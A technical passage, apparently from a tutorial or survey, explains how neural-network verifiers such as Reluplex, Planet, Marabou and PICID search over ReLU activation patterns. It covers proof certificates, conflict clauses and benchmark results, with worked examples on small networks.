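Now z1 + z2 is at most 16/7, or about 2.29, which is below the required 5/2, so the program for 1?1 is infeasible without a further split. The update takes two programs, one for the new bound and one to repeat the test, which is the same number here as the split it replaces. In a larger network, the avoided split could have led to many more programs.

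In this example, the bound computation must include the violation y ≤ −1/2. Without it, the new lower bound on s2 would be −4/3. Repeating the update could never raise that bound above −1, because the input (0, 1) fits the phases in 1?1 and has s2 = −1. Even l = −1 would allow z1 + z2 to be as high as 8/3.

A solver can also infer phases from bounds, without solving a linear program. Reluplex does this by rearranging equations, as Katz and colleagues describe. If one variable is a weighted sum of others, their bounds imply bounds on it. In query C, the output equation gives

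z3 = (z1 + z2 − y)/2 ≥ (0 + 0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4.

The third ReLU must therefore be active in any counterexample, and z1 + z2 must be at least 5/2. Since neither output can exceed 2, each must be at least 1/2, so the first two ReLUs must be active as well. Only the pattern 111 remains, and solving one linear program rules it out, with no splits, instead of the seven programs in the tree.

Planet makes similar inferences each time it fixes a phase, by passing bounds forwards and backwards through the network. Ehlers notes that this takes time linear in the size of the network, much less than a call to the linear-programming solver takes.

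### Reluplex repairs before it splits

Reluplex tries to find a counterexample without choosing phases. For each ReLU, it keeps s and z as separate variables and lets z temporarily differ from max(0, s). The simplex method already lets variables violate their bounds during the search, and Reluplex also lets them violate the ReLU constraints.

In the simplex method, each equation defines one variable, called basic, in terms of non-basic variables. The method can change the non-basic variables directly, and the equations then determine the basic ones. To change a basic variable, it first performs a pivot, which rewrites the equations so that this variable swaps roles with a non-basic one.

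Reluplex first uses pivots and updates to bring every variable within its bounds. It then looks for a ReLU whose input s and output z are inconsistent and repairs it, either by changing z to max(0, s) or by changing s to z. If a repair pushes other variables out of bounds, Reluplex corrects those before it returns to the ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the steps on their two-ReLU network. Its equations are s1 = x, s2 = −x and y = z1 + z2, so its output is |x|, although they describe it as always equal to the input. The difference does not affect their query, which asks for an x between 0 and 1 such that y lies between 1/2 and 1. Each equation has an auxiliary variable that equals the difference between its two sides and must be 0.

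| Step | x | s1 | z1 | s2 | z2 | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1/2 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | y differs from z1 + z2 |
| Pivot and raise z1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | z1 differs from ReLU(s1) |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising s1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | s1 differs from x |
| Pivot and raise x | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | s2 differs from −x |
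| Pivot and lower s2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | none |

The final values satisfy every constraint, so the query is SAT with x = 1/2. Reluplex repaired one ReLU and never split.

Repairs alone might go on forever, because fixing one ReLU can break another. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs and related pivots for each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. This limit guarantees termination, because each ReLU allows only finitely many repairs before a split, each branch can split on each ReLU at most once, and suitable simplex rules ensure that the steps in between end.

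Bound tightening removes many of the remaining ReLUs. Reluplex tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot and the bounds in all equations once every few thousand pivots. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to fix all the others.

The appendix to the Reluplex paper also suggests a shortcut for ReLUs that are almost stable. If s is known to be at least −ε for a tiny ε, the solver can assume s ≥ 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Unlike a relaxation, this removes true behaviours, so only a SAT answer remains reliable.

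### Planet and branch and bound

Planet searches over phases explicitly. Before its Boolean solver makes each new choice, a linear program with triangle relaxations tests the current partial pattern. If the program is infeasible, Planet records a conflict clause to avoid trying the same combination again. If the program is feasible and every phase is fixed, the query is SAT.

Ehlers's paper prints the constraint for an active ReLU as z ≥ s, which the relaxation already contains. The SAT answer is correct only if the constraint is z = s.

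Planet also gets information from feasible linear programs by having the solver minimise the sum of the open ReLUs' outputs. This tends to push each z down to max(0, s), the ReLU's correct value. Planet then stores the phases of these ReLUs as a feasible combination. If the Boolean solver later selects a subset of these phases, Planet doesn't need to solve another linear program.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, a general method for finding the minimum of a function. The paper reduces the query to one number for each input, which is zero or negative exactly when that input is a counterexample. For query C this number could be y + 1/2. The solver then looks for the minimum of this number over the region.

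A relaxation gives a lower bound on the minimum for each partial pattern, and the solver discards the partial pattern if this bound is positive. Running the network on any input gives an upper bound, and if that bound is zero or negative, the input is a counterexample. For query B, the quantity being minimized is 3/4 − y, which is −1/4 at (1/2, 0), so a solver that tries this input can stop without solving any linear program.

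Bunel and colleagues point out that Reluplex's repairs work as a search for such an input, whereas Planet has no such early search and reports SAT only once it has a complete pattern. Reluplex's relaxation also allows more false pairs than Planet's triangle, because it in effect uses only z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u. These constraints don't include the lower bound l, so raising the lower bound on s2 from −2 to −1/3 would not shrink the relaxation.

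General-purpose solvers for mixed-integer programs (linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers) can run the same kind of search. Each ReLU gets a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·δ and z ≤ s − l·(1 − δ). Setting δ = 1 gives the active phase and δ = 0 the inactive one, so the values of δ determine the activation pattern. If the solver lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, the possible pairs (s, z) form exactly the triangle.

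This is why good bounds matter so much to these solvers too. Ehlers tested 500 queries about a small network that predicts collisions between two vehicles. The network has 21 ReLUs and a layer of units that each output the largest of their inputs. The commercial solver Gurobi was too slow to be practical on the plain encoding, but after Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints, it was slightly faster than Planet on most queries.

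### ACAS Xu in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. With a limit of four hours per query, two of the four logic-based solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. From its logs, the researchers found that it was quick whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out whenever it needed them.

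The comparison may have put Gurobi at a disadvantage, because its encoding used a very large constant M in place of real bounds on s. With l = −M and u = M, the triangle relaxation allows z to be as large as M/2 when s = 0, so it is nearly useless unless the solver computes tighter bounds.

The main experiment tested ten properties. Four of them show how much the size of the search varied:

| Property | Result | Total splits | Mean maximum depth | Total time |
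|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low score for "clear of conflict" if the intruder is slow and distant | 41 networks UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 1,522,384 | 47 | 110 hours |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" if the intruder is ahead and approaching | 42 networks UNSAT | 52,080 | 22 | 7.8 hours |
| 4: no "clear of conflict" if the intruder is ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 networks UNSAT | 23,940 | 21 | 3.5 hours |
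| 8: only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after a "weak left", if vertical separation is large | 1 network SAT | 116,697 | 69 | 11 hours |

For property 1, the 41 proofs took about 37,000 splits each on average. The depth, meaning the largest number of nested splits in a search, averaged 47 over the networks. A complete binary tree of that depth would contain about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ splits, so most branches must have ended much earlier. Even at depth 47, the search has left at least 253 of the 300 ReLUs unsplit, and refuting such a partial pattern rules out up to 2²⁵³ patterns (about 10⁷⁶).

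The searches for properties 3 and 4 were much smaller, which is consistent with their smaller input regions. Both properties restrict the distance to a 300-foot range and the intruder's direction to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, whereas property 1 does not restrict the angles. The search for property 7, which covers almost the full range of inputs, timed out on the only network tested.

In a separate experiment, Katz and colleagues varied the size of the region. They tested whether the advisory for each of five inputs stayed the same when every input value could change by up to δ. For one input, the answer was UNSAT for all five values of δ, but a tenfold increase in δ made the proof take over 2,000 times as long: 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05, 4,344 at 0.075 and 14,560 at 0.1.

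### Solvers in 2026

The 2026 competition included an ACAS Xu benchmark of 186 queries, with properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per query. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck answered every query. They found that the property held in 139 queries and failed in 47. These queries include property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had timed out.

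Better hardware accounts for some of this progress, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors. The methods have also changed. For example, PyRAT splits the input region instead of the ReLUs when a network is small. Cutting the region in half along one input tightens the bounds on both halves, which can make many ReLUs stable at once. When a network has only five inputs, this is often more effective than fixing the phase of one ReLU at a time.

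α,β-CROWN mostly replaces the linear programs with bound propagation. It bounds each open ReLU's output between two linear functions of s and substitutes these through the network, which yields a linear bound on the output. A graphics processor can do this for many partial patterns in parallel. The tool then adjusts the bounding functions to tighten the result.

Query A shows why the adjustment helps. For every slope a between 0 and 1, z3 ≥ a·s3, so

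y ≤ (1 − 2a)·(z1 + z2) + 2a.

With a = 0, this gives y ≤ 3, because the triangles limit z1 + z2 to 3. With a = 1, it gives y ≤ 2. Neither bound settles the query, but a = 1/2 gives y ≤ 1, the same bound as the linear program.

One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that never splits. It searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation alone. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold in the ACAS Xu benchmark. The other 85 needed either splits or better bounds than SuperSimple computes.

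Another benchmark, relusplitter, replaces stable units with unstable ones, which makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. For example, if a ReLU's pre-activation s always lies between 1 and 3, its output equals 2 + ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s), where both new ReLUs are unstable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck nevertheless answered all 120 queries, while SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold.

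α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, or about 94%. Some of these networks use nonlinearities other than ReLUs. Each of the 24 benchmarks is worth up to 100 points, and the best tool on a benchmark receives all 100 even if it leaves queries unanswered. The top four tools were α,β-CROWN with 2344.0 points, Vibecheck with 2278.6, PyRAT with 1813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1725.5, out of a possible 2400.

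### When the tree stays exponential

The competition also has a benchmark, sat_relu, that encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the hardness proofs do. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. The largest possible network has 700 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries, with time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per query.

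This does not contradict the hardness results, which concern how difficulty grows with problem size. Random formulas with 100 variables are easy for an ordinary Boolean solver. The unsatisfiable half was clearly harder for several tools. NNV and n2v found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the others unsatisfiable. SuperSimple's 31 correct UNSAT answers are difficult to interpret because the organisers marked 14 of its other answers as wrong.

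The construction from the hardness proof shows why relaxation works poorly on such queries. It forces an input x to be 0 or 1 by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the pre-activation 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU's output to be as large as x. An output of x satisfies the condition, so the relaxation allows every x between 0 and 1.

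A solver can then set every undecided variable to 1/2. This satisfies any clause with at least two undecided literals, since their values add to at least 1. The linear program therefore stays feasible until the solver has fixed enough phases that some clause has no true literal and at most one undecided literal.

In some cases, we can calculate how large the tree must be. Take an odd number n of inputs between 0 and 1, and constrain them to add up to n/2. The query is whether the expressions x − ReLU(2x − 1), one for each input x, can add up to 0. No expression can be negative, so they add up to 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. The answer is UNSAT because the inputs would then add up to a whole number, and n/2 is not a whole number.

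A search over phases cannot use this argument. Each split sets one input to 0 or 1, and the relaxation lets the unset inputs take any value in between. As long as at most n/2 inputs are set to 0 and at most n/2 to 1, the unset inputs can make up the missing amount, so the relaxation stays feasible. Every branch therefore needs at least (n + 1)/2 splits, and the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. With 99 ReLUs, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Updating the bounds after every split shortens a branch by at most one split.

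A different relaxation or an extra constraint could handle this particular family. But if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, any solver that spends only polynomial time on each partial pattern must still examine exponentially many of them, in the number of variables, on some 3-SAT networks.

Current solvers can also time out on trained networks. Konstantin Kaulen tested six image classifiers trained to make robustness proofs easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, about 5% overall but 14% on one of the wider networks.

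Kaulen then selected 60 of these properties for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN again did best, answering 38. The selection deliberately favoured hard cases, so the 63% success rate is a poor guide to typical queries. The result shows that a solver that splits only when necessary can still have more partial patterns than it can examine in the time available.

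## How refuted patterns are learned from and proved empty

An UNSAT answer is a claim that none of the 2ⁿ cells, one for each pattern, contains a counterexample. Running the network cannot confirm this, and a solver's answer alone is weak evidence. Solvers are large programs, most of them compute with rounded floating-point numbers, and some gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition. A solver can provide better evidence if, each time it discards a partial pattern, it records a short calculation that proves the pattern contains no counterexample. The calculation also shows which phases caused the contradiction, so the solver can avoid other patterns that share them.

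### Farkas certificates

If we multiply several linear inequalities by nonnegative numbers and add them, any point that satisfies all of them also satisfies the sum. If the sum is 0 ≤ −1/2, no point can satisfy them all. The multipliers then form a Farkas certificate, named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas.

Query C asks whether y ≤ −1/2 is possible on the square. If the third ReLU is inactive, five inequalities are enough for a contradiction:

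| Inequality | Multiplier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| z1 + z2 − 2·z3 − y ≤ 0 | 1 | the output equation |
| y ≤ −1/2 | 1 | the violation |
| −z1 ≤ 0 | 1 | ReLU outputs are never negative |
| −z2 ≤ 0 | 1 | ReLU outputs are never negative |
| z3 ≤ 0 | 2 | the third ReLU is inactive |

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −1/2. This rules out all four patterns in ??0, and the calculation uses neither the phases of the first two ReLUs nor the bounds of the square.

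In general, the inequalities have the form M·v ≤ r, where v is the vector of variables. A certificate is a vector λ of multipliers with λ ≥ 0, λᵀM = 0 and λᵀr < 0. If some v satisfied the inequalities, then 0 = λᵀM·v ≤ λᵀr < 0, which is impossible. Conversely, by Farkas's lemma, every infeasible system has such a certificate. If the coefficients are rational, the multipliers can be rational too.

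Gokavarapu proves that an infeasible system in d variables always has a short certificate, with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. If we scale the multipliers to add up to 1, they satisfy d + 1 equations, and λᵀr reaches its minimum over all such vectors at a corner, which has at most d + 1 nonzero entries. The example has four variables, and its certificate uses exactly five inequalities. For a complete pattern of an ACAS Xu network, we can write all the constraints in terms of the five inputs, so six of the more than 300 inequalities are enough to refute it.

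The same method proves bounds. Adding the first four inequalities in the table and dividing by 2 gives the earlier bound z3 ≥ 1/4 for counterexamples to query C. This bound implies that the third ReLU is active, but that step needs a separate rule about ReLUs because it is not a sum of linear inequalities. A proof has to state where it uses the rule.

### Certificates from a solver

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adapts Farkas's lemma to Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits. Marabou stores a query as a list of equations and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Its certificates contain one multiplier, possibly negative, for each equation. The multipliers combine the equations into a single equation whose right side is 0. A checker then computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds, using the upper bound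 of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If this value is negative, the equation cannot hold within the bounds.

For query C with the third ReLU inactive, the certificate is a single −1, which multiplies the output equation and gives

−z1 − z2 + 2·z3 + y = 0.

The left side is at most −1/2 because z1 and z2 are at least 0, z3 is at most 0, and y is at most −1/2.

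For each ReLU, Marabou also adds a nonnegative variable a = z − s. To make a ReLU active, it sets the upper bound of a and the lower bound of s to 0. To make it inactive, it sets the upper bounds of s and z to 0. A split therefore changes only bounds, so every certificate in the search consists of multipliers for the same equations.

This form tolerates some rounding by the solver. Suppose that the third ReLU is active and the first is inactive. If we multiply the equations for y, s3 and a3 by −1, 2 and −2, they combine into

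z1 + z2 + y + 2·a3 − 2 = 0.

Here z1 and a3 are 0, z2 is at most 2 and y is at most −1/2, so the left side is at most −1/2. If rounding had changed the multiplier −1 to −0.99, the maximum would be −0.475, which is still negative, so the inexact multipliers would still give an exact proof. But if the maximum is only slightly below 0, a rounding error can invalidate the certificate.

### Proof trees and checkers

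Each certificate refutes only one partial pattern, so to prove that no counterexample exists, the solver records its search tree and attaches a certificate to every leaf. At any input, each ReLU is in at least one of its two phases, so if neither half of a split contains a counterexample, the partial pattern above it contains none either. Repeating this argument from the leaves up to the root rules out a counterexample in all 2ⁿ patterns.

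The search tree for query C has four leaves. In the last three, the third ReLU is active, so a violation requires z1 + z2 ≥ 5/2. Each row of the table leads to the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/2.

| Leaf | Contradictory constraints | Phases fixed on the branch | Phases the certificate uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ??0 | y ≤ −1/2, y = z1 + z2 − 2·z3, z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0, z3 = 0 | 3 inactive | 3 inactive |
| 0?1 | z1 + z2 ≥ 5/2, z1 = 0, z2 ≤ 2 | 3 active, 1 inactive | 3 active, 1 inactive |
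| 101 | z1 + z2 ≥ 5/2, z1 ≤ 2, z2 = 0 | 3 active, 1 active, 2 inactive | 3 active, 2 inactive |
| 111 | z1 + z2 ≥ 5/2, z1 + z2 = 2·x1, x1 ≤ 1 | all three active | all three active |

The bounds z1 ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 2 need their own proofs. Marabou records them as bound lemmas. Each lemma includes a certificate for a linear bound, such as s2 ≤ 2, and the ReLU rule that turns it into another bound, here z2 ≤ 2. Lemmas can also replace splits. The inferences that settled query C without splitting become a proof tree with a single node containing five lemmas and one final certificate.

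A checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. It then walks through the tree, confirms that each split covers both phases of one ReLU, and tests every lemma and every leaf. It only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions, and never has to search or solve a linear program. Even if the solver used a faulty heuristic or rounded badly when it found the multipliers, the checker either finds a valid contradiction or rejects the proof. The property may still hold when the checker rejects its proof.

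A user still has to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* treats it as trusted code, which is reasonable because it is much simpler than a solver. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) instead proves its checker correct, using Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The paper proves the needed direction of Farkas's lemma in Imandra, and then proves that whenever the checker accepts a contradiction, the verification query is unsatisfiable.

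Each leaf is easy to check, but a proof tree has as many leaves as the search tree. For the family of queries in which 99 inputs must add up to 99/2, a proof by phase splits with the triangle relaxation would need at least 2⁵⁰ certificates.

### Conflict clauses

In the proof tree for query C, the only fact about the first ReLU used in the certificate for 101 is z1 ≤ 2, which holds in both phases. The same calculation therefore rules out 001, and the solver can record that no counterexample has the second ReLU inactive and the third active. This record is called a conflict clause. Written as an "or", it requires the second ReLU to be active or the third to be inactive.

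The solver could instead record all the decisions on the branch (first ReLU active, second inactive, third active). The resulting clause is also correct, but it excludes only the pattern 101. For a network with n ReLUs, a clause with k phases excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ patterns, so leaving out ten unnecessary phases makes it exclude about a thousand times as many.

Within a single tree search, a clause that contains every decision on the refuted branch is almost useless, because every later branch already differs from that one in at least one decision. A shorter clause can apply in parts of the tree that the solver has not yet visited.

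A SAT solver, which looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of clauses, can manage these records. It treats each ReLU's phase as a true-or-false variable. If the current phases match all but one of those in an impossible combination, the SAT solver gives the remaining ReLU the opposite of its phase in that combination, without calling the linear-programming solver.

The four certificates for query C produce four clauses:

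- the third ReLU is active
- the first is active or the third is inactive
- the second is active or the third is inactive
- at least one of the three is inactive

The clause that mentions only the third ReLU forces it to be active. The next two clauses then force the first and second ReLUs to be active, which contradicts the last clause. No pattern satisfies all four clauses, so the answer is UNSAT.

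Recomputing the bounds gives even shorter clauses. Suppose the solver makes only the first ReLU inactive. Then z1 = 0 and z2 ≤ 2, so s3 lies between −1 and 1 instead of between −1 and 3. The upper side of the third ReLU's triangle becomes

z3 ≤ (s3 + 1)/2 = (z1 + z2)/2,

so y = z1 + z2 − 2·z3 is at least 0. This rules out every pattern in which the first ReLU is inactive. By symmetry, the same argument works for the second ReLU, and the third has its one-phase clause already. The three one-phase clauses leave only 111, which one more certificate refutes.

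When a solver reads a clause from such a certificate, it has to trace each derived bound back to the phases behind it. When we add up the inequalities for the inactive first ReLU, z1 cancels, and the sum never uses the constraint z1 = 0 directly. But the sum does use the triangle's upper side, which is valid only because s3 ≤ 1, and this bound depends on z1 = 0. A solver that ignored this dependency would record a clause with no phases, meaning that no counterexample exists, which is true for query C but is not proved by this calculation.

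### Shrinking the proofs

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of tracing to remove unnecessary lemmas. Marabou records every lemma as soon as it is derived, long before it is clear whether the final proof will need it. The minimization algorithm starts from the certificate of a refuted leaf. The sign of each coefficient shows which bound the certificate uses, and if that bound came from a lemma, the algorithm keeps the lemma and examines its certificate in the same way. Lemmas are numbered in order of derivation, and the algorithm considers only earlier lemmas at each step, so it cannot loop.

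It can also remove some lemmas that a certificate does use. In one of the paper's examples, the largest possible value of the left side is −2, and one lemma has lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. The variable has coefficient 1, so without the lemma the largest value is −1. This is still negative, so the lemma is unnecessary. The algorithm tries the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops when removing another would exceed the remaining margin. As printed, it also removes a lemma that uses up the margin exactly. At a leaf this would leave 0 ≤ 0, which is no contradiction, so the comparison there has to be strict.

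The researchers tested the method on six sets of queries. In the table, proof size is the average number of certificates for leaves and lemmas. All averages cover only the queries that every version of the solver completed.

| Benchmark | Proof size before and after | Checking time before and after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 and 52,890 | 66.4 s and 7.8 s | +10.7% |
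| CERSYVE (safety certificates for controllers) | 163,592 and 51,284 | 13.8 s and 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| CORA (image classifier) | 49,202 and 8,820 | 1,633 s and 266 s | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 and 34,853 | 2.7 s and 1.9 s | −1.9% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 and 8,017 | 0.32 s and 0.11 s | +5.4% |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 55,067 and 10,119 | 5.9 s and 1.0 s | +1.7% |

Most of the reduction comes from discarding lemmas that no certificate uses. For ACAS Xu, this step alone reduces the average proof to 59,231 certificates.

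Smaller proofs also let the solver finish more queries, because it can delete unused lemmas during the search. With 16 GB of memory and five hours per query, the original version solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. With only the tracing step added, the solver finished 151 and ran out of time on the other 29. Also removing lemmas with small effects made the proofs slightly smaller, but the solver then finished only 148 queries.

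### PICID

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) use the same tracing in *PICID* to learn conflict clauses. Their solver combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver. CaDiCaL manages the phases and clauses, and calls Marabou to choose which phase to fix next. Marabou chooses by combining a scoring rule from SAT solving with its own, then updates the bounds and checks whether the linear constraints can still hold. If Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID traces the certificate back through its lemmas to the decisions behind it. These decisions form the conflict clause, which CaDiCaL uses to undo some earlier decisions. If Marabou infers a phase from the bounds, PICID gives CaDiCaL a clause that justifies it, obtained in the same way.

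Planet also gives conflict clauses to a SAT solver, but it shortens them by calling the linear-programming solver repeatedly. PICID reads them from proofs that Marabou has already produced, so every clause comes with its own proof.

PICID writes the complete proof in Alethe, a standard format for logic-based solvers. Each CaDiCaL step combines existing clauses into a new one. For example, "the third ReLU is active" and "the first is active or the third is inactive" together give "the first is active". Each Marabou certificate becomes a step that lists the equations and bounds with their multipliers. The proof ends with a clause that contains no phases and therefore cannot hold.

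An independent program, Carcara, checks the proof with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Unlike the Imandra checker, Carcara has not been formally proved correct. But Isac and colleagues point out that the Imandra checker does not support basic optimisations solvers rely on, so it is practical only for small networks.

The evaluation used 1,820 queries from four benchmarks. The main baseline was Marabou with the same proof format but without CaDiCaL or clause learning. The time limit per query was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and the MNIST_FC image classifiers, and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. Each entry gives the number of SAT answers followed by the number of UNSAT answers.

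| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou with Alethe proofs | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 40 + 82 | 42 + 95 | 45 + 110 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 10 + 7 | 10 + 8 | 10 + 10 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 578 + 202 | 620 + 246 | 632 + 263 |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 36 + 165 | 25 + 209 | 54 + 215 |

On a single core, PICID solved 1,255 queries and the baseline solved 1,120. On UNSAT queries that all versions solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as the baseline. Results on SAT queries were mixed, and PICID found fewer counterexamples than the baseline on MNIST_FC. This is plausible because conflict clauses help a solver discard patterns but do not directly help it find a violating input.

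Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of PICID's proofs were valid. The single-core version produced 504 proofs, of which 500 were valid. But it gave 558 UNSAT answers, and 54 of them have no proof because preprocessing settled those queries before proof production began, so about 90% of the UNSAT answers came with a valid proof. On 16 cores, 527 of 598 UNSAT answers came with a valid proof. Of the other 71, 12 had larger proofs on which Carcara ran out of time or memory.

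Carcara rejected two of the four single-core proofs that were not fully valid, and the other two contained holes. Marabou tests each certificate before writing it. If the test fails, PICID marks the step as unproved and continues, which leaves a hole in the proof. PICID wrongly answered UNSAT on one CERSYVE query, although Marabou alone had found a counterexample. That proof had holes, so a user could tell that it was incomplete and see which parts of the search to re-examine.

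Preprocessing is a more serious gap. Marabou first translates the network and the property into equations, bounds and ReLU constraints, then simplifies them. PICID's proofs start from this simplified query. If preprocessing introduced an error, Carcara could accept a valid proof about a query that doesn't match the original network and property.

Checking is also slow. On the ACAS Xu queries that PICID proved UNSAT on one core, verification took 631 seconds on average and checking took another 503. On 16 cores, checking took 1,014 seconds on average. Isac and colleagues suspect the average was higher because the parallel workers do not share clauses and so prove similar facts separately.

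Solvers that produce less detailed proofs, or none, are much faster. NeuralSAT answered all 180 ACAS Xu queries, and its UNSAT answers took 76 seconds on average. But only 58 of its 135 UNSAT answers had a proof that its checker accepted, compared with 94 for single-core PICID. NeuralSAT's checker repeatedly calls a mixed-integer solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can have the same rounding errors as the verifier. On queries that all the tools solved, the checker needed 731 seconds per proof on average, while Carcara needed 114 for PICID's proofs.

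Isac and colleagues explain that PICID is slower than the leading solvers because it does not use symbolic, incomplete methods, which settle many queries quickly but cannot settle all of them. Isac and colleagues leave proofs for these methods to future work because their results are harder to prove.

### Reusing clauses for related queries

Verifiers often have to answer many similar queries about one network. For example, a verifier tries one radius after another to find the largest change to an image that cannot alter its class. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the conflict clauses from earlier queries instead of starting again each time.

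A clause carries over to a new query if the query concerns the same network, its input region lies inside the old one, and its set of violating outputs lies inside the old set. Any counterexample to the new query with the excluded phases would also be a counterexample to the old query, which the clause rules out. Partial patterns refuted during the old query remain refuted even if the solver then found a counterexample or ran out of time.

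For instance, all the clauses from query C hold for the stricter violation y ≤ −3/4 on the same square. They might not hold for query B, whose violating outputs are different. At (2/5, 0) the third ReLU is inactive and y = 4/5, so a solver that kept the clause "the third ReLU is active" would miss this counterexample.

Enlarging the region can also invalidate a clause. If both inputs can range from −2 to 2, the point (5/4, −3/2) gives y = −3/4 with the first ReLU inactive, so "the first ReLU is active" no longer holds. But "the third ReLU is active" remains valid for query C on any region, because its certificate does not use the input bounds. Containment is therefore sufficient but not necessary for reuse, and a solver that kept the certificates could reuse more clauses.

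Elsaleh and colleagues store only the clauses, and each clause contains every decision on its branch. Such clauses are nearly useless within the search that produced them, but a later query may reach the same combination again. Their version of Marabou loads the old clauses into CaDiCaL, which checks every new partial pattern against them and infers further phases. The researchers tested it on three tasks:

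- For 1,000 handwritten digits, the verifier searched for the largest safe radius by repeatedly narrowing an interval. A query could reuse clauses only from queries with a larger radius. The average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images completed rose from 160 to 185.
- For 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the verifier halved the input region whenever it ran out of time, so each half could reuse all the clauses from the whole. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.
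- For traffic-sign images, the verifier looked for small sets of pixels that determine the predicted class. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced clauses that later queries could use. On these, the average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the verifier usually reached smaller sets sooner.

In the spacecraft task, the clauses discarded a partial pattern or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per query on average. They may still have nearly halved the time because discarding a partial pattern near the top of the tree can avoid a large search. Clauses that contained only the phases each refutation used would apply more often, but Elsaleh and colleagues leave this for future work because finding those phases takes extra analysis.

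## What a satisfying pattern returns as a counterexample

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the violating input, so it needs no proof tree. The solution to the pattern's linear program also shows how the violation arises and can be used to find a set of similar counterexamples.

### What the solution contains

Query B asks whether the three-ReLU network can output 3/4 or more on the square. For the pattern 110, a solver might return the input (0.4, 0). If every s and z is a variable of its own, the solution gives a value for each of the nine variables:

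| x1 | x2 | s1 | z1 | s2 | z2 | s3 | z3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The input alone is enough to refute the property, and the other values show how the network violates it. The first two ReLUs each output 0.4, and the third, which would lower y, is inactive because 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 1.

The pattern then gives all the counterexamples that arise in the same way. In the cell of 110 the output is 2·x1, so a violation requires x1 ≥ 3/8. Together with the cell's own inequalities, this gives

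3/8 ≤ x1 ≤ 1/2 and |x2| ≤ x1,

a trapezium with corners (3/8, ±3/8) and (1/2, ±1/2). Every point in it is a counterexample. For any network, the violating inputs that share a pattern and an alternative form such a polyhedron, because the cell, the region and the violation all consist of linear inequalities. Writing it down takes no search once one counterexample is available, because a run of the network gives the pattern and the masked matrix products give the inequalities.

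Other patterns may have violating polyhedra too. Query B has six:

| Pattern | Violating inputs | Share of the total violating area |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3/8 ≤ x1 ≤ 1/2 and −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 7/48 |
| 111 | 1/2 ≤ x1 ≤ 5/8 and −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 9/48 |
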